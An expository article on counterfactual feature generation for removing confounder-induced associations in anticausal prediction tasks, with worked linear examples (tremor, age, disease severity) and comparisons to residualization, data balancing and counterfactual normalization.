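# Counterfactual data generation for removing confounder-induced associations from predictors

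## Confounded prediction tasks and why adjustment is wanted

Counterfactual data generation computes what a predictive model's inputs would have been without the influence of a third variable, and uses the computed inputs for both training and prediction. A model trained on medical records, brain scans or text learns any association in its training data that helps it predict. Some of these associations exist because the condition being predicted produces the measurements. Others exist because a third variable, such as a patient's age or the hospital that collected the data, affects the measurements and is also associated with the condition. Associations of this second kind can vanish or reverse in another population, which makes predictions that rely on them less accurate. Elias Chaibub Neto of Sage Bionetworks, a research organisation in Seattle, developed a simple version of the method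 for linear models, called "causality-aware" prediction, in papers from 2020 and 2021.

Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks*, explains the idea with three variables: the severity of a disease, a symptom, and age. Suppose a doctor wants to predict severity from a symptom such as the strength of a tremor. Tremor strength is the feature, X, which the predictor takes as input, and severity is the outcome, Y, which it predicts. Age is the confounder, A. Older patients tend to have more severe disease, and age also directly strengthens the tremor among people of equal severity. Strong tremor is therefore associated with severe disease in the records partly because severe disease causes tremor, and partly because older patients tend to have both. The spurious association is the part of the association between X and Y that arises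 through age.

### Causal diagrams and the direction of prediction

A causal diagram shows each variable as a node and each direct causal influence as an arrow, with no loops. The example has three arrows: A → Y, A → X and Y → X. Association travels along arrows, and also up one arrow and down another, so the path X ← A → Y makes tremor and severity correlate. A path that carries association is called active. A path is blocked at a collider, a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head, unless one looks only at cases with a particular value of that variable.

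Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization*, defines A as a confounder of X and Y if one active path leads from A to X without passing through Y, and another leads from A to Y without passing through X. A does not have to cause Y. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that most machine learning papers use "confounder" differently, some of them for the misleading feature itself. Those papers would call the snow behind a polar bear a confounder for an animal classifier, whereas in the causal usage the confounder would be the region where the photo was taken, which influences both the animal and the background.

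Each node in the diagram has a structural equation, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. For the tremor this is X = f(A, Y, W), where W stands for everything else that makes one patient's tremor stronger than another's. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, stress that such functions not only describe observed relations but also give the value that would result if an input were changed. We can therefore define the counterfactual feature, X_c, as the tremor a patient would have had if age had not influenced it, with severity and W unchanged.

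Predicting severity from tremor means predicting a cause from its effect, against the direction of the arrow Y → X. Schölkopf and colleagues call this anticausal prediction, and they call it causal prediction when the features cause the outcome. Predicting splicing patterns from a genomic sequence is causal, because the cell's machinery works from the sequence. Recognising a handwritten digit is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 drives the hand that produces the image. Chaibub Neto also classes diagnosis from brain scans as anticausal. The disease alters the structure of the brain and the structure determines the pixels, so the pixels are symptoms in the same sense as the tremor patterns that an accelerometer picks up in Parkinson's disease. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), which looks back at the 2012 work, classifiers seemed more often than not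 to predict a cause from its effects.

The causal direction matters because it indicates which distribution should stay the same across populations. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect carries no information about how common each value of the cause is, so either can change without the other. In an anticausal task, the mechanism is P(X | Y), the distribution of symptoms at a given severity. A predictor estimates P(Y | X), which by Bayes' rule also depends on P(Y). The same tremor is therefore stronger evidence of severe disease in a specialist ward, where severe disease is more common, than in a general practice.

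Their analysis leaves confounders out. When age is included, the distribution one hopes is stable becomes P(X | A, Y), the symptoms at a given age and severity, and the one likely to change is P(A, Y), the way age and severity occur together. A difference in distribution between the training data and the data the predictor is later used on is called a dataset shift, and the shift of interest here is in P(A, Y).

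### Selection bias

P(A, Y) differs between datasets largely because of how patients get into them. *Stable predictions for health related anticausal prediction tasks affected by selection biases* (Chaibub Neto, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) describes two hypothetical hospitals, with race as the confounder. Hospital 1 is the best-equipped hospital for severe cases in a mostly white city, so white patients with severe disease are overrepresented in its records. Hospital 2 plays the same role in a mostly non-white city, so non-white patients with severe disease are overrepresented there. Although the biology is the same in both places, the association between race and severity has opposite signs in the two sets of records, and a classifier trained at hospital 1 may fail at hospital 2.

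Age (A) can also become associated with severity (Y) because of how cases entered the dataset, even with no causal link between the two. This is called selection bias. Let S equal 1 for patients in the dataset and 0 for everyone else, and suppose age and severity both affect S. S is then a collider, so the path A → S ← Y carries no association in the whole population. The hospital's records contain only patients with S = 1, and that restriction opens the path.

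For example, age and disease severity are unrelated in a region with 100 people in each of four groups: old with severe disease, old with mild disease, young with severe disease, and young with mild disease. Hospital 1 admits 80 of the old severe patients, 20 of the old mild ones, and 40 from each young group, so 80 per cent of its old patients have severe disease, compared with 50 per cent of its young patients. A hospital in the same region with the admission numbers for old and young swapped would show the reverse association.

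Only some patterns of admission create an association between age and severity. If old age doubles the chance of admission and severe disease triples it, so that a patient with both is six times as likely to be admitted, age and severity remain unrelated among those admitted. A hospital can therefore have many old patients and many severe cases without having confounded records. The records are confounded only if old age and severe disease coincide more often than their separate totals imply.

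Selection of this kind does not change P(X | A, Y), because admission depends only on age and severity. Chaibub Neto considers shifts in P(A, Y) much more common in diagnostic work than shifts in P(X | A, Y), which would require physiological differences in how the disease presents. This is plausible as a claim about biology but less certain for admission, since people often go to hospital because of their symptoms, and selection on the symptom itself also changes P(X | A, Y). Schölkopf and colleagues mention cases of this sort, from earlier work by Storkey, in which selection based on an effect shifts both the distribution of the cause and the mechanism.

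### The linear model and its running numbers

Chaibub Neto writes the task as a pair of linear structural equations. For one feature and one confounder they are:

X = γ_XA·A + γ_XY·Y + W

Y = γ_YA·A + noise

All three variables have mean 0 and variance 1. This loses no generality, because subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation puts any linear model in this form. The coefficients are then in units of standard deviations, so if two patients are equally ill and one is a standard deviation older, the older patient's tremor is on average γ_XA standard deviations stronger. W is independent of age and severity.

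The covariance of tremor and severity follows by substituting the equation for X:

Cov(X, Y) = γ_XA·Cov(A, Y) + γ_XY·Var(Y) + Cov(W, Y)

Var(Y) is 1, Cov(W, Y) is 0, and Cov(A, Y) is γ_YA. What remains is

Cov(X, Y) = γ_XY + γ_XA·γ_YA

The term γ_XY comes from the arrow Y → X, while the spurious association is the product γ_XA·γ_YA, which comes from the path X ← A → Y. This decomposition follows Sewall Wright's method of path analysis, which multiplies the coefficients along each path and adds the products. With several features and confounders, the coefficients become matrices and the formula has the same form: Cov(X, Y) = Γ_XY + Γ_XA·Cov(A)·Γ_YAᵀ.

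The tremor example has these values:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| γ_XY | effect of severity on the tremor | 0.5 |
| γ_XA | direct effect of age on the tremor | 0.4 |
| γ_YA | link between age and severity | 0.6 |
| Var(W) | variance of the tremor's noise term | 0.35 |
| γ_XA·γ_YA | spurious part of Cov(X, Y) | 0.24 |
| Cov(X, Y) | total | 0.74 |

About a third of the association that a predictor would find, 0.24 out of 0.74, comes through age. (The noise variance of 0.35 is what brings the variance of X to exactly 1.)

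γ_YA is the correlation between age and severity, and it need not be a causal effect. Admissions can produce it as well as biology can. Suppose the table describes hospital 1, and that at hospital 2 the correlation is −0.6 while the equation for the tremor stays the same. The covariance of tremor and severity at hospital 2 is then 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26. A linear predictor fitted at hospital 1 has a slope of 0.74, and its mean squared error doubles from 0.45 at hospital 1 to 0.90 at hospital 2, close to the error of 1 from guessing the average severity for every patient.

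The arrows in the causal graph are assumptions. In the example, the correlations are 0.74 between tremor and severity, 0.7 between tremor and age, and 0.6 between age and severity, and a linear model in which tremor causes severity fits all three just as well. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) notes more generally that opposing causal models can be equally compatible with the same training set, so every method for mitigating bias rests on causal assumptions about the data, as well as ethical assumptions about which pathways to preserve and which to remove.

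### When to leave the confounding in

A spurious association can be useful for prediction. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and light at night. The phase of the moon affects both, so the brightness of the night sky predicts the tide fairly well, even though lighting up the sky would not move the tide. The correlation is also stable over time. According to *Feature salience* (2026), confounding can be this stable when the confounder's links to the feature and to the outcome are both natural phenomena that hold across domains.

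If the confounding is stable and helps prediction, removing it only lowers accuracy. A linear predictor on the raw tremor explains 55 per cent of the variance in severity. Removing age's direct contribution from the tremor reduces this to 42 per cent. If the population were certain never to change and every patient's age were known, it would be best to give the predictor both tremor and age, which together explain 56 per cent.

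Chaibub Neto concedes this in a footnote but replies that researchers are seldom in that position. They typically have a single dataset, unrepresentative of the places where the predictor will be used, and split it at random into training and test sets. Both sets came from the same selection process, so a predictor that uses the spurious association scores well on the test set, and adjustment appears to hurt performance even when it would improve performance elsewhere.

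In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove this observation for fair representation learning, a related family of methods that train a network so that its internal representation of an image is independent of a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. The proof splits the image into features that the disease causes and features that the attribute causes. Removing the attribute makes a difference only if its features help predict the label in the training data beyond what the disease's features already reveal. Removing it does no harm only if its features add no such information in the test data. Both conditions cannot hold when the training and test data have the same distribution. Jones and colleagues use this result to explain why benchmarks with identically distributed training and test data had found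 no consistent gain from such methods.

The theorem does not apply exactly to counterfactual features. X_c still correlates with age through severity, and removing a confounder can improve prediction in an unchanged population if the confounder was masking the effect. For example, if age weakened the tremor (γ_XA = −0.4), the raw covariance would be 0.26 and adjustment would restore it to 0.5. But the warning about evaluation still applies: when confounding helps prediction, a test set drawn from the training population cannot show the benefit of adjustment.

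*Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) treats age as a shortcut that medical imaging networks exploit, but calls strict age invariance "often undesirable" because age also encodes clinically meaningful variation. Its method flattens only the dominant age trend. The tremor example has the same difficulty. Part of γ_YA may come from biology, since older people do get sicker, and part may come from admissions. Subtracting γ_XA·A from the tremor removes the spurious association due to both.

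If the confounder is race or sex, people may also want to adjust so that predictions don't draw on its direct influence, even when the association is stable. Chaibub Neto lists removing such influence among the uses of the method.

### Balancing the cases instead

When the target population is known, a simpler remedy is to leave every patient's tremor as recorded and change how many patients of each kind the predictor learns from. Chaibub Neto and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that affects a third of the target population and is twice as common in men as in women. Because of selection, sex and disease are more strongly linked in the training set of 10,000 people than in the target population. Randomly dropping people from the over-represented groups restores the target's proportions, as does resampling people from the under-represented groups.

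Reweighting achieves the same without dropping any cases. Each case is weighted in proportion to the target population's P(A, Y) divided by the training set's. If men and women are equally numerous, men with the disease make up two ninths of the target population. If they make up 40 per cent of the training set, each of them gets a weight of 0.56.

This suffices as long as P(X | A, Y) is the same in both populations. Matching P(A, Y) then matches the whole joint distribution, so the predictor learns from data distributed as in the target population, including any confounding that helps prediction there. Chaibub Neto and colleagues, following Subbaswamy and Saria, call such methods reactive because they need data or knowledge from the target population. Proactive methods must handle shifts that nobody has specified in advance.

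When the target is unknown, a common substitute is to balance the training data until A and Y are independent. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) defines joint balancing as multiplying the training distribution by P(A)·P(Y)/P(A, Y). In the tremor example, this removes the spurious 0.24 from the training data and leaves a covariance of 0.5. But every new patient's tremor still contains 0.4·A. The resulting predictor is right for a population in which age and severity are unrelated, but in any other population its error still varies with the association between them.

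Schrouff and colleagues showed that balancing is enough to give a stable predictor if some part of the input contains all of the input's information about Y and is independent of the confounder given Y. They tested this by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or larger than 5, using images with a strip of red or blue noise across the top. With colour and class strongly linked in training, accuracy was 94 per cent on similar images, 72 per cent on images without the link, and 38 per cent in the worst group. After joint balancing, the network could use the digit and ignore the strip, and its accuracy was 88 per cent on the images without the link and 84 per cent in the worst group.

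In another version, the strip's colour depended on the digit's class as well as on the auxiliary factor. Balancing the data then failed. Accuracy was 90 per cent on the balanced data but 67 per cent on evaluation images without that entanglement, and close to zero in the worst group. A single tremor score has the same problem. Age affects every part of it, whichever patients are chosen for training, so the score itself has to be corrected.

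## How counterfactual features are computed in a linear model

To correct a patient's tremor score, an analyst has to know how much of it comes from age. In the linear model that amount is γ_XA·A. The training data contain every patient's tremor, age and severity, so least-squares regression can estimate γ_XA.

### The computation on training data

Chaibub Neto computes the counterfactual feature as follows:

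1. Regress the feature on the confounder and the outcome together, which gives estimates of γ_XA and γ_XY.
2. Take each case's residual, W = X − γ_XA·A − γ_XY·Y.
3. Rebuild the feature without the confounder term: X_c = γ_XY·Y + W.

For example, a patient one standard deviation above average in both age and severity of illness (A = 1, Y = 1) might have a tremor of 1.1. Age accounts for 0.4 of the tremor and severity for 0.5, leaving W = 0.2. The rebuilt tremor leaves out age's contribution, so it is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

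Subtracting age's contribution from the recorded tremor gives the same number, 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. This holds for every case, because the severity terms cancel:

X_c = γ_XY·Y + (X − γ_XA·A − γ_XY·Y) = X − γ_XA·A

The shorter form does not include severity, so a hospital that knows γ_XA can correct a new patient's tremor measurement before knowing how ill the patient is.

The regression itself does need severity. A regression on age alone, as in residualization, would give age a coefficient of 0.7, and 0.3 of that is really the effect of severity, which rises with age. When both variables are in the regression, their coefficients have to reproduce the tremor's correlations with age (0.7) and with severity (0.74):

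γ_XA + 0.6·γ_XY = 0.7

0.6·γ_XA + γ_XY = 0.74

The only solution is γ_XA = 0.4 and γ_XY = 0.5.

The corrected tremor has a covariance of 0.5 with severity and a variance of 0.5² + 0.35 = 0.6, so a linear predictor trained on it has a slope of 0.83. This predictor gives the example patient a severity of 0.58, while one trained on the raw tremor predicts 0.81. The raw prediction is closer to the patient's true severity of 1, but only because older patients at hospital 1 tend to be sicker, which isn't true at hospital 2.

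Chaibub Neto requires more cases than regression variables and no strong collinearity among those variables, but the noise need not be normally distributed. The collinearity condition matters most when confounding is severe. Other things equal, the variance of the estimated age coefficient is proportional to 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between age and severity. The variance is about 1.6 times as large at r = 0.6 as at r = 0, and about 10 times as large at r = 0.95. Any error in the coefficient leaves an error in the counterfactual feature. If the true coefficient is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.3, the "corrected" tremor still contains 0.1·A.

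### Pearl's three steps and the changed equation

The procedure adapts a method by the computer scientist Judea Pearl for working out what would have happened in a particular case under different circumstances. Pearl's first step, abduction, infers the case's noise terms from what actually happened. The second, action, changes the model to match the supposed circumstances. The third, prediction, runs the changed model with the same noise terms. For the example patient, abduction gives W = 0.2 and prediction gives 0.7.

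Chaibub Neto's action step differs from Pearl's. Pearl's action, written do(A = a), sets a variable to a value by replacing the variable's own equation with that value. Chaibub Neto instead changes the equation that produces the feature from X = f(A, Y, W) to X = f(Y, W), without setting any variable to a value.

The two actions give different results. Suppose the correlation between age and severity comes entirely from age's effect on severity. Under do(A = 0), the example patient is of average age. Severity then falls from 1 to 0.4, since 0.6 of it came from age, and the tremor falls to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4. Under the changed equation, the patient's age and severity stay the same, and only age's direct contribution to the tremor disappears, leaving a tremor of 0.7.

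Chaibub Neto relates this to the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals as statements about other possible worlds. The other world is usually one in which somebody acted differently, but here it is one with different laws, in which age does not strengthen anyone's tremor. The change therefore applies to the whole population.

Replacing age with a fixed value a only in the tremor's equation produces a feature equivalent to X_c. Single-world intervention graphs, a notation from Thomas Richardson and James Robins, show this by splitting the node for age in two. One half keeps the patient's real age and still influences severity, while the other passes a to the tremor. The resulting tremor, γ_XA·a + γ_XY·Y + W, differs from X_c only by a constant, so its covariance with severity is 0.5 for any a. With standardised variables, the average age is zero, so X_c, the tremor "without the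 influence of age", is the tremor patients would have if age affected it as the average age does.

### Why the outcome must stay untouched

In an anticausal task, a change to the model yields the right covariance only if it leaves severity (Y) unchanged. Chaibub Neto works out two alternatives that do change severity: applying do(A = a) throughout, and deleting the arrow from age to severity while keeping the one from age to tremor. Both remove the part of severity that came from age, so its variance drops from 1 to 1 − γ_YA² = 0.64, and its covariance with tremor becomes γ_XY·(1 − γ_YA²) = 0.32 instead of the correct 0.5.

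One unit of severity still adds 0.5 to the tremor in these counterfactual worlds, but the patients differ less in severity, so the covariance between severity and tremor is lower than the 0.5 left by joint balancing, which keeps the recorded spread of severity. A practical objection is that the predictor has to learn the severities that doctors recorded, and an altered severity describes a patient no doctor has seen.

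When the features cause the outcome, the analyst must instead leave the features unchanged and simulate the outcome. For one feature, the analyst regresses Y on A and X and computes Y_c = γ_YX·X + W_Y. Chaibub Neto points out that the residual W_Y is only available for cases whose outcome is already known, so the method cannot produce stable predictions for new cases in a causal task. It can still estimate how accurate a predictor would have been in the same population without the confounding.

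### Several features and confounders

Features often affect one another. A stronger tremor, for instance, makes handwriting worse. Let X₁ be the tremor, with the same equation as before and noise W₁, and let X₂ be a score for handwriting difficulty:

X₂ = 0.5·X₁ + 0.1·A + 0.2·Y + U₂

where U₂ is independent noise. Substituting 0.4·A + 0.5·Y + W₁ for X₁ gives

X₂ = 0.3·A + 0.45·Y + W₂, with W₂ = 0.5·W₁ + U₂

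The tremor no longer appears in the equation. The new age coefficient, 0.3, combines the direct effect of age on handwriting (0.1) with its effect through the tremor (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). The link between the two features now appears as a covariance of 0.175 between the noise terms, because W₂ contains half of W₁.

An analyst can regress handwriting on age and severity, and estimate coefficients of 0.3 and 0.45, without knowing that tremor affects handwriting. If the example patient has U₂ = 0.1, the recorded handwriting score is 0.95 and the corrected score is 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65. Deleting age from both of the original equations gives the same result, because tremor is then 0.7 and the handwriting score is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.65.

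The analyst would run the same regressions if poor handwriting caused the tremor. But adding the tremor to the regression for handwriting would be a mistake. The age coefficient would then be 0.1, and subtracting 0.1·A from the handwriting score would not remove the 0.2·A that comes through the tremor.

Chaibub Neto states the general result with matrices. Let Θ_XX hold the effects of the features on each other, and Θ_XA and Θ_XY the direct effects of the confounders and the outcome on the features:

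X = Θ_XX·X + Θ_XA·A + Θ_XY·Y + U

Moving Θ_XX·X to the left and multiplying by the inverse of I − Θ_XX gives

X = Γ_XA·A + Γ_XY·Y + W

where Γ_XA = (I − Θ_XX)⁻¹·Θ_XA, Γ_XY = (I − Θ_XX)⁻¹·Θ_XY and W = (I − Θ_XX)⁻¹·U. The inverse always exists, because a causal diagram has no loops. One can therefore list the features so that each comes after its causes, and Θ_XX then has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, which makes the determinant of I − Θ_XX equal to 1. Causal links among the confounders move into the confounders' noise terms in the same way.

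The analyst needs to know which variables are confounders and that the outcome causes the features, but does not need to know the rest of the causal diagram. Including a variable that is unrelated to a feature does little harm, since its coefficient approaches zero as the data grow. Omitting a confounder is more serious, because the regression then cannot identify the effects and the predictions remain confounded.

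### Keeping only the direct, mediated or spurious part

Severity can also affect the tremor through a third variable, called a mediator. Suppose doctors prescribe a higher dose of medication, M, to sicker patients, and the medication weakens the tremor. If severity has an effect of 0.5 on the dose and the dose has an effect of −0.2 on the tremor, the indirect effect of severity is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1. The total effect of 0.5 might then consist of this indirect effect and a direct effect of 0.6. Chaibub Neto regresses the feature on the confounders, mediators and outcome in one regression, then rebuilds the feature from the residual and whichever term is of interest.

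| Association kept | Rebuilt feature | Covariance with Y | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (Y → X) | γ_XY·Y + W | γ_XY | 0.6 |
| Mediated (Y → M → X) | γ_XM·M_c + W | γ_XM·γ_MY | −0.1 |
| Spurious (X ← A → Y) | γ_XA·A + W | γ_XA·γ_YA | 0.24 |

M_c is the mediator after the same correction, M − γ_MA·A. Training a predictor on the spurious version shows how much accuracy can come from the confounder alone. If the confounder is race or sex, this can reveal its influence on a model that does not take it as an input.

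The three covariances add up to the total of 0.74 only because age does not affect the dose in this example. If age affected the dose with γ_MA = 0.3, the path X ← M ← A → Y would add −0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.036. Chaibub Neto's diagram has an arrow from confounder to mediator, but the paper's formula for the total covariance omits this path.

If the only goal is to adjust for confounding, the simplest approach is to leave the mediator out of the regression. The severity coefficient is then the total effect, 0.5, and the age coefficient includes any influence of age through the dose, so the subtraction removes that influence along with age's direct effect. Whether to keep the mediated part depends on how stable it is. Hospitals prescribe differently, so a predictor that relies on the effect of medication may not transfer from one to another.

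### Counterfactual normalization

*Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) presents an earlier method motivated by differences in prescribing. In its example, a hospital screens for meningitis, which can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure. Smoking raises the risk of meningitis. It also causes heart disease, which doctors treat with beta blockers, and these drugs lower blood pressure too. The records include blood pressure and beta blocker use but not smoking, and how often doctors prescribe beta blockers to smokers varies between hospitals.

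Subbaswamy and Saria call a path to the outcome unstable if it contains an unrecorded variable or the selection variable S. The path from beta blockers through smoking to meningitis is unstable. A variable is vulnerable if an active unstable path connects it to the outcome.

The method starts with all recorded variables as inputs. It follows active paths outward from the outcome, shortest first, and drops every vulnerable variable. In the example, it drops beta blockers. Blood pressure then becomes vulnerable too, through the path blood pressure ← beta blockers ← smoking → meningitis, and dropping it leaves the predictor with no inputs.

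Node-splitting recovers part of what was lost by adding a variable to the diagram for the blood pressure the patient would have had without beta blockers. Meningitis influences this untreated pressure, and the recorded pressure is the untreated pressure plus the drug's effect. Recorded pressure is therefore a collider between the untreated pressure and the drug, so the path to smoking stays blocked as long as the predictor does not use recorded pressure. To compute the untreated pressure, Subbaswamy and Saria fit an equation for blood pressure to training data, including meningitis as a cause, and subtract the drug's estimated effect from the recorded pressure. This requires the causes to act additively, without interactions.

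The method then reconsiders each dropped variable, taking effects before their causes. It restores a variable that now has a stable path to the outcome and no unstable one. If all the unstable paths run through recorded direct causes of the variable, the method adds a split version instead. Splitting cannot help when an unstable path leaves the variable through one of its effects. In a larger example with age, treatments and a chronic condition, the final inputs are age and blood pressure corrected for treatment and chronic condition.

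Smoking links beta blockers to meningitis, which makes them a confounder in Chaibub Neto's sense, so that method would make the same subtraction. Chaibub Neto notes that the two methods also compute identical features for the diagram of one confounder and ten features used in that paper's simulations.

The methods differ in what the analyst has to know. Counterfactual normalization needs the whole causal diagram, including the arrows among features, which is hard to supply for hundreds of measurements. But the diagram determines which variables are safe to use unaltered and which ones subtraction cannot correct. An analyst with only a list of confounders has to decide that separately. A follow-up paper, *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019), also relies on a causal diagram, one that marks the mechanisms expected to differ between populations.

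Subbaswamy and Saria first tested the method on simulated linear data for the meningitis example. They trained on one population, in which the effect of smoking on beta blocker use was 2, and tested on 100 others, in which it ranged from −3 to 7. The corrected predictor's error stayed constant. The error of a predictor using recorded blood pressure and beta blockers grew roughly with the square of the effect's shift from 2, although this predictor could be more accurate than the corrected one when the shift was small.

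In a second simulation, a chronic condition was positively associated with the disease at the first of two hospitals and negatively at the second, and the effect of treatment on blood pressure faded over time. Subbaswamy and Saria measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one.

| Inputs | First hospital | Second hospital |
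|---|---|---|
| Recorded variables | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Corrected blood pressure | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Adding the corrected feature was not enough while the classifier could still use the vulnerable variables. The correction also removed variation unrelated to the disease, which made sick and healthy patients easier to tell apart. The squared distance between the group means, divided by the sum of the group variances, was 3.13 for the corrected pressure and 0.66 for the best of the recorded variables. But the benefit depended on accurate estimates. When Subbaswamy and Saria added enough random error to the corrected values, the classifier did worse at the second hospital than one that also had the vulnerable variables.

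The test on real data used hospital records of 27,633 patients, 388 of whom had sepsis with impaired blood clotting. The feature was a measure of clotting, which Subbaswamy and Saria corrected for treatments, chronic conditions and age. They created selection bias in the training data by discarding 90 per cent of the patients who had received treatment but did not have sepsis. Because sepsis was rare, the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of a classifier's alarms are correct, was the more informative score. The corrected model scored lower than the uncorrected one on biased test data (0.38 against 0.45) but higher on data without the added bias (0.30 against 0.24).

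This supports the method under favourable conditions. The selection depended only on treatment and sepsis, so it could not alter how these affect clotting. The correction also did not come from the data alone, because Subbaswamy and Saria built in strong prior assumptions about the direction and size of the effects, partly because there were so few sepsis cases. Each model declined partly because sepsis was rarer in the unbiased data (1.4 per cent compared with 2 per cent), but that cannot explain why the two models' ranking reversed.

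## How the construction differs from residualization

Residualization, the usual way to adjust a feature for a confounder, leaves the outcome out of the regression. In the tremor example, an analyst would regress the tremor on age alone and give the predictor the residual, the part of the tremor that age does not predict. This residualized feature, X_r, and the counterfactual feature, X_c, are both the recorded tremor minus a multiple of age, but the multiples differ.

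### Residualization in neuroimaging

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, call the procedure confound regression. They describe it as perhaps the most common way to control for confounders when predicting something about a person from a brain scan. The features are voxels, the small volumes that make up a scan, and their data have over 400,000 of them. The analyst fits a separate regression for each voxel, with the confounder as the only explanatory variable, and subtracts the fitted values from the voxel's values.

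As a test case, Snoek and colleagues classified 217 people as men or women from their grey matter, with brain size as the confounder. Men have larger brains on average, and the researchers wanted to know whether local differences in anatomy also distinguish the sexes. They therefore used regression to remove all the information about sex that the scans shared with brain size, and counted only the remainder as "true signal". When they fitted the regressions once to the whole dataset, the classifier sometimes did significantly worse than chance. Refitting them on the training part of each cross-validation split solved this.

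Residualization can also remove too much when the goal is prediction. Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, predicted age from the brain activity of 9,302 people. They treated head motion as the confounder because older people move more in the scanner. The average error was 4.8 years without adjustment and 8.2 years after residualization, worse than the 7.1 years for models trained on shuffled ages. The scans did contain information about age beyond motion, since a model trained on unadjusted scans had an error of 5.1 years on test participants chosen so that age and motion were unrelated.

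Chyzhyk and colleagues attribute the failure to the removal of variance that age and motion share. This probably explains only part of it, because a well-fitted linear predictor with useless features would guess the average age and do no worse than chance. But the linear model shows that removing shared variance does hurt prediction.

### What a regression on age alone estimates

Severity depends on age through Y = γ_YA·A + W_Y, where W_Y is the part of a patient's severity that age does not predict. Substituting this into the equation for the tremor gives

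X = γ_XA·A + γ_XY·(γ_YA·A + W_Y) + W

X = (γ_XA + γ_XY·γ_YA)·A + γ_XY·W_Y + W

A regression on age alone estimates the whole coefficient in brackets, which is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Subtracting 0.7·A therefore removes part of the effect of severity along with age's direct effect. The two adjusted features are

X_c = γ_XY·Y + W

X_r = γ_XY·W_Y + W = X_c − γ_XY·γ_YA·A

The counterfactual tremor, X_c, reflects a patient's full severity, while the residualized tremor, X_r, reflects only the part of severity that age does not predict. For the patient who is one standard deviation above average in both age and severity, with a recorded tremor of 1.1, X_c is 0.7 and X_r is 0.4.

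If age had no direct effect on the tremor (γ_XA = 0), there would be no spurious association to remove and X_c would equal the recorded tremor, but residualization would still subtract 0.3·A. If age instead had a direct effect of −0.3, this would exactly offset the tendency of older patients to be sicker. Tremor and age would be uncorrelated, so residualization would change nothing, even though age would be masking part of the effect of severity. The raw covariance between tremor and severity would be 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32, and the counterfactual correction would restore it to 0.5.

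If the correlation between age and severity comes entirely from age's effect on severity, the residualized tremor X_r has its own causal meaning. It is the tremor under Pearl's do(A = 0), which was also 0.4 for the example patient, and it reflects the severity the patient would have had at average age instead of the recorded severity. If the correlation comes from hospital admissions, X_r does not have this meaning.

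### The covariance theorems

The covariance of each adjusted feature with severity takes one line to derive. W is uncorrelated with severity, which has variance 1, so

Cov(X_c, Y) = γ_XY·Var(Y) + Cov(W, Y) = γ_XY

Subtracting γ_XY·γ_YA·A from X_c gives X_r, and Cov(A, Y) is γ_YA, so

Cov(X_r, Y) = γ_XY − γ_XY·γ_YA·γ_YA = γ_XY·(1 − γ_YA²)

In the example, these are 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32, compared with 0.74 for the recorded tremor. Both methods completely remove the direct effect of age, γ_XA, so it appears in neither formula. They differ only in what else they remove.

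Chaibub Neto proves the general result for any number of features and confounders:

Cov(X_c, Y) = Γ_XY

Cov(X_r, Y) = Γ_XY·(1 − Γ_YA·Cov(A)·Γ_YAᵀ)

The product subtracted from 1 is R², the share of the outcome's variance that a linear regression on all the confounders explains. It lies between 0 and 1, so a residualized feature never covaries more strongly with the outcome than its counterfactual version does. The two covariances are equal only if the confounders do not predict the outcome or the outcome has no effect on the feature. When confounders are correlated with one another, the proof replaces them with uncorrelated combinations, which changes neither the residualized nor the counterfactual features.

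The factor 1 − R² is the same for every feature, and adding a variable to the list of confounders can only reduce it. Suppose an analyst adds education to the list, and age and education together explain half the variance in severity. The covariance between residualized tremor and severity then falls from 0.32 to 0.25, even if education has no effect on tremor.

The theorem also holds when the true relationships are not linear, because the proof requires only that the residual W be uncorrelated with age and severity, which least squares guarantees. But γ_XY is then only a coefficient in the best linear fit, and the "counterfactual" feature may still contain some of the confounder's influence.

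A drop in accuracy after residualization is therefore weak evidence that the original accuracy was spurious. For example, *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* classifies people by how they control their actions, using activity in one brain region. The AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.68 under three definitions of the groups, and 0.63 after the researchers residualized demographic, psychological and task-related confounders. The 0.63 suggests that the region carries information beyond the confounders. The decline does not measure how much of the original score was spurious, because residualization lowers the covariance even for a feature that the confounders never influenced.

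### Estimating the age effect in healthy people

Some neuroimaging researchers avoided this problem years before the causality-aware papers. In *Age Correction in Dementia*, Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller (2011) estimated the effect of age on each voxel from healthy people only, then subtracted it from the scans of both healthy people and patients. They warned that subtracting an age effect estimated from patients could also remove disease-related changes.

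In the linear model, fitting the age regression only on healthy participants produces the counterfactual feature. These participants all have the same value of Y, so the disease cannot inflate the age coefficient, and a regression on age alone estimates γ_XA. This requires a group in which the outcome does not vary, which a continuous measure such as tremor severity may not provide. It also requires age to affect patients' brains in the same way as healthy people's brains. *Julearn*, which describes a software library for machine learning, lists fitting on healthy participants as an option for confound regression.

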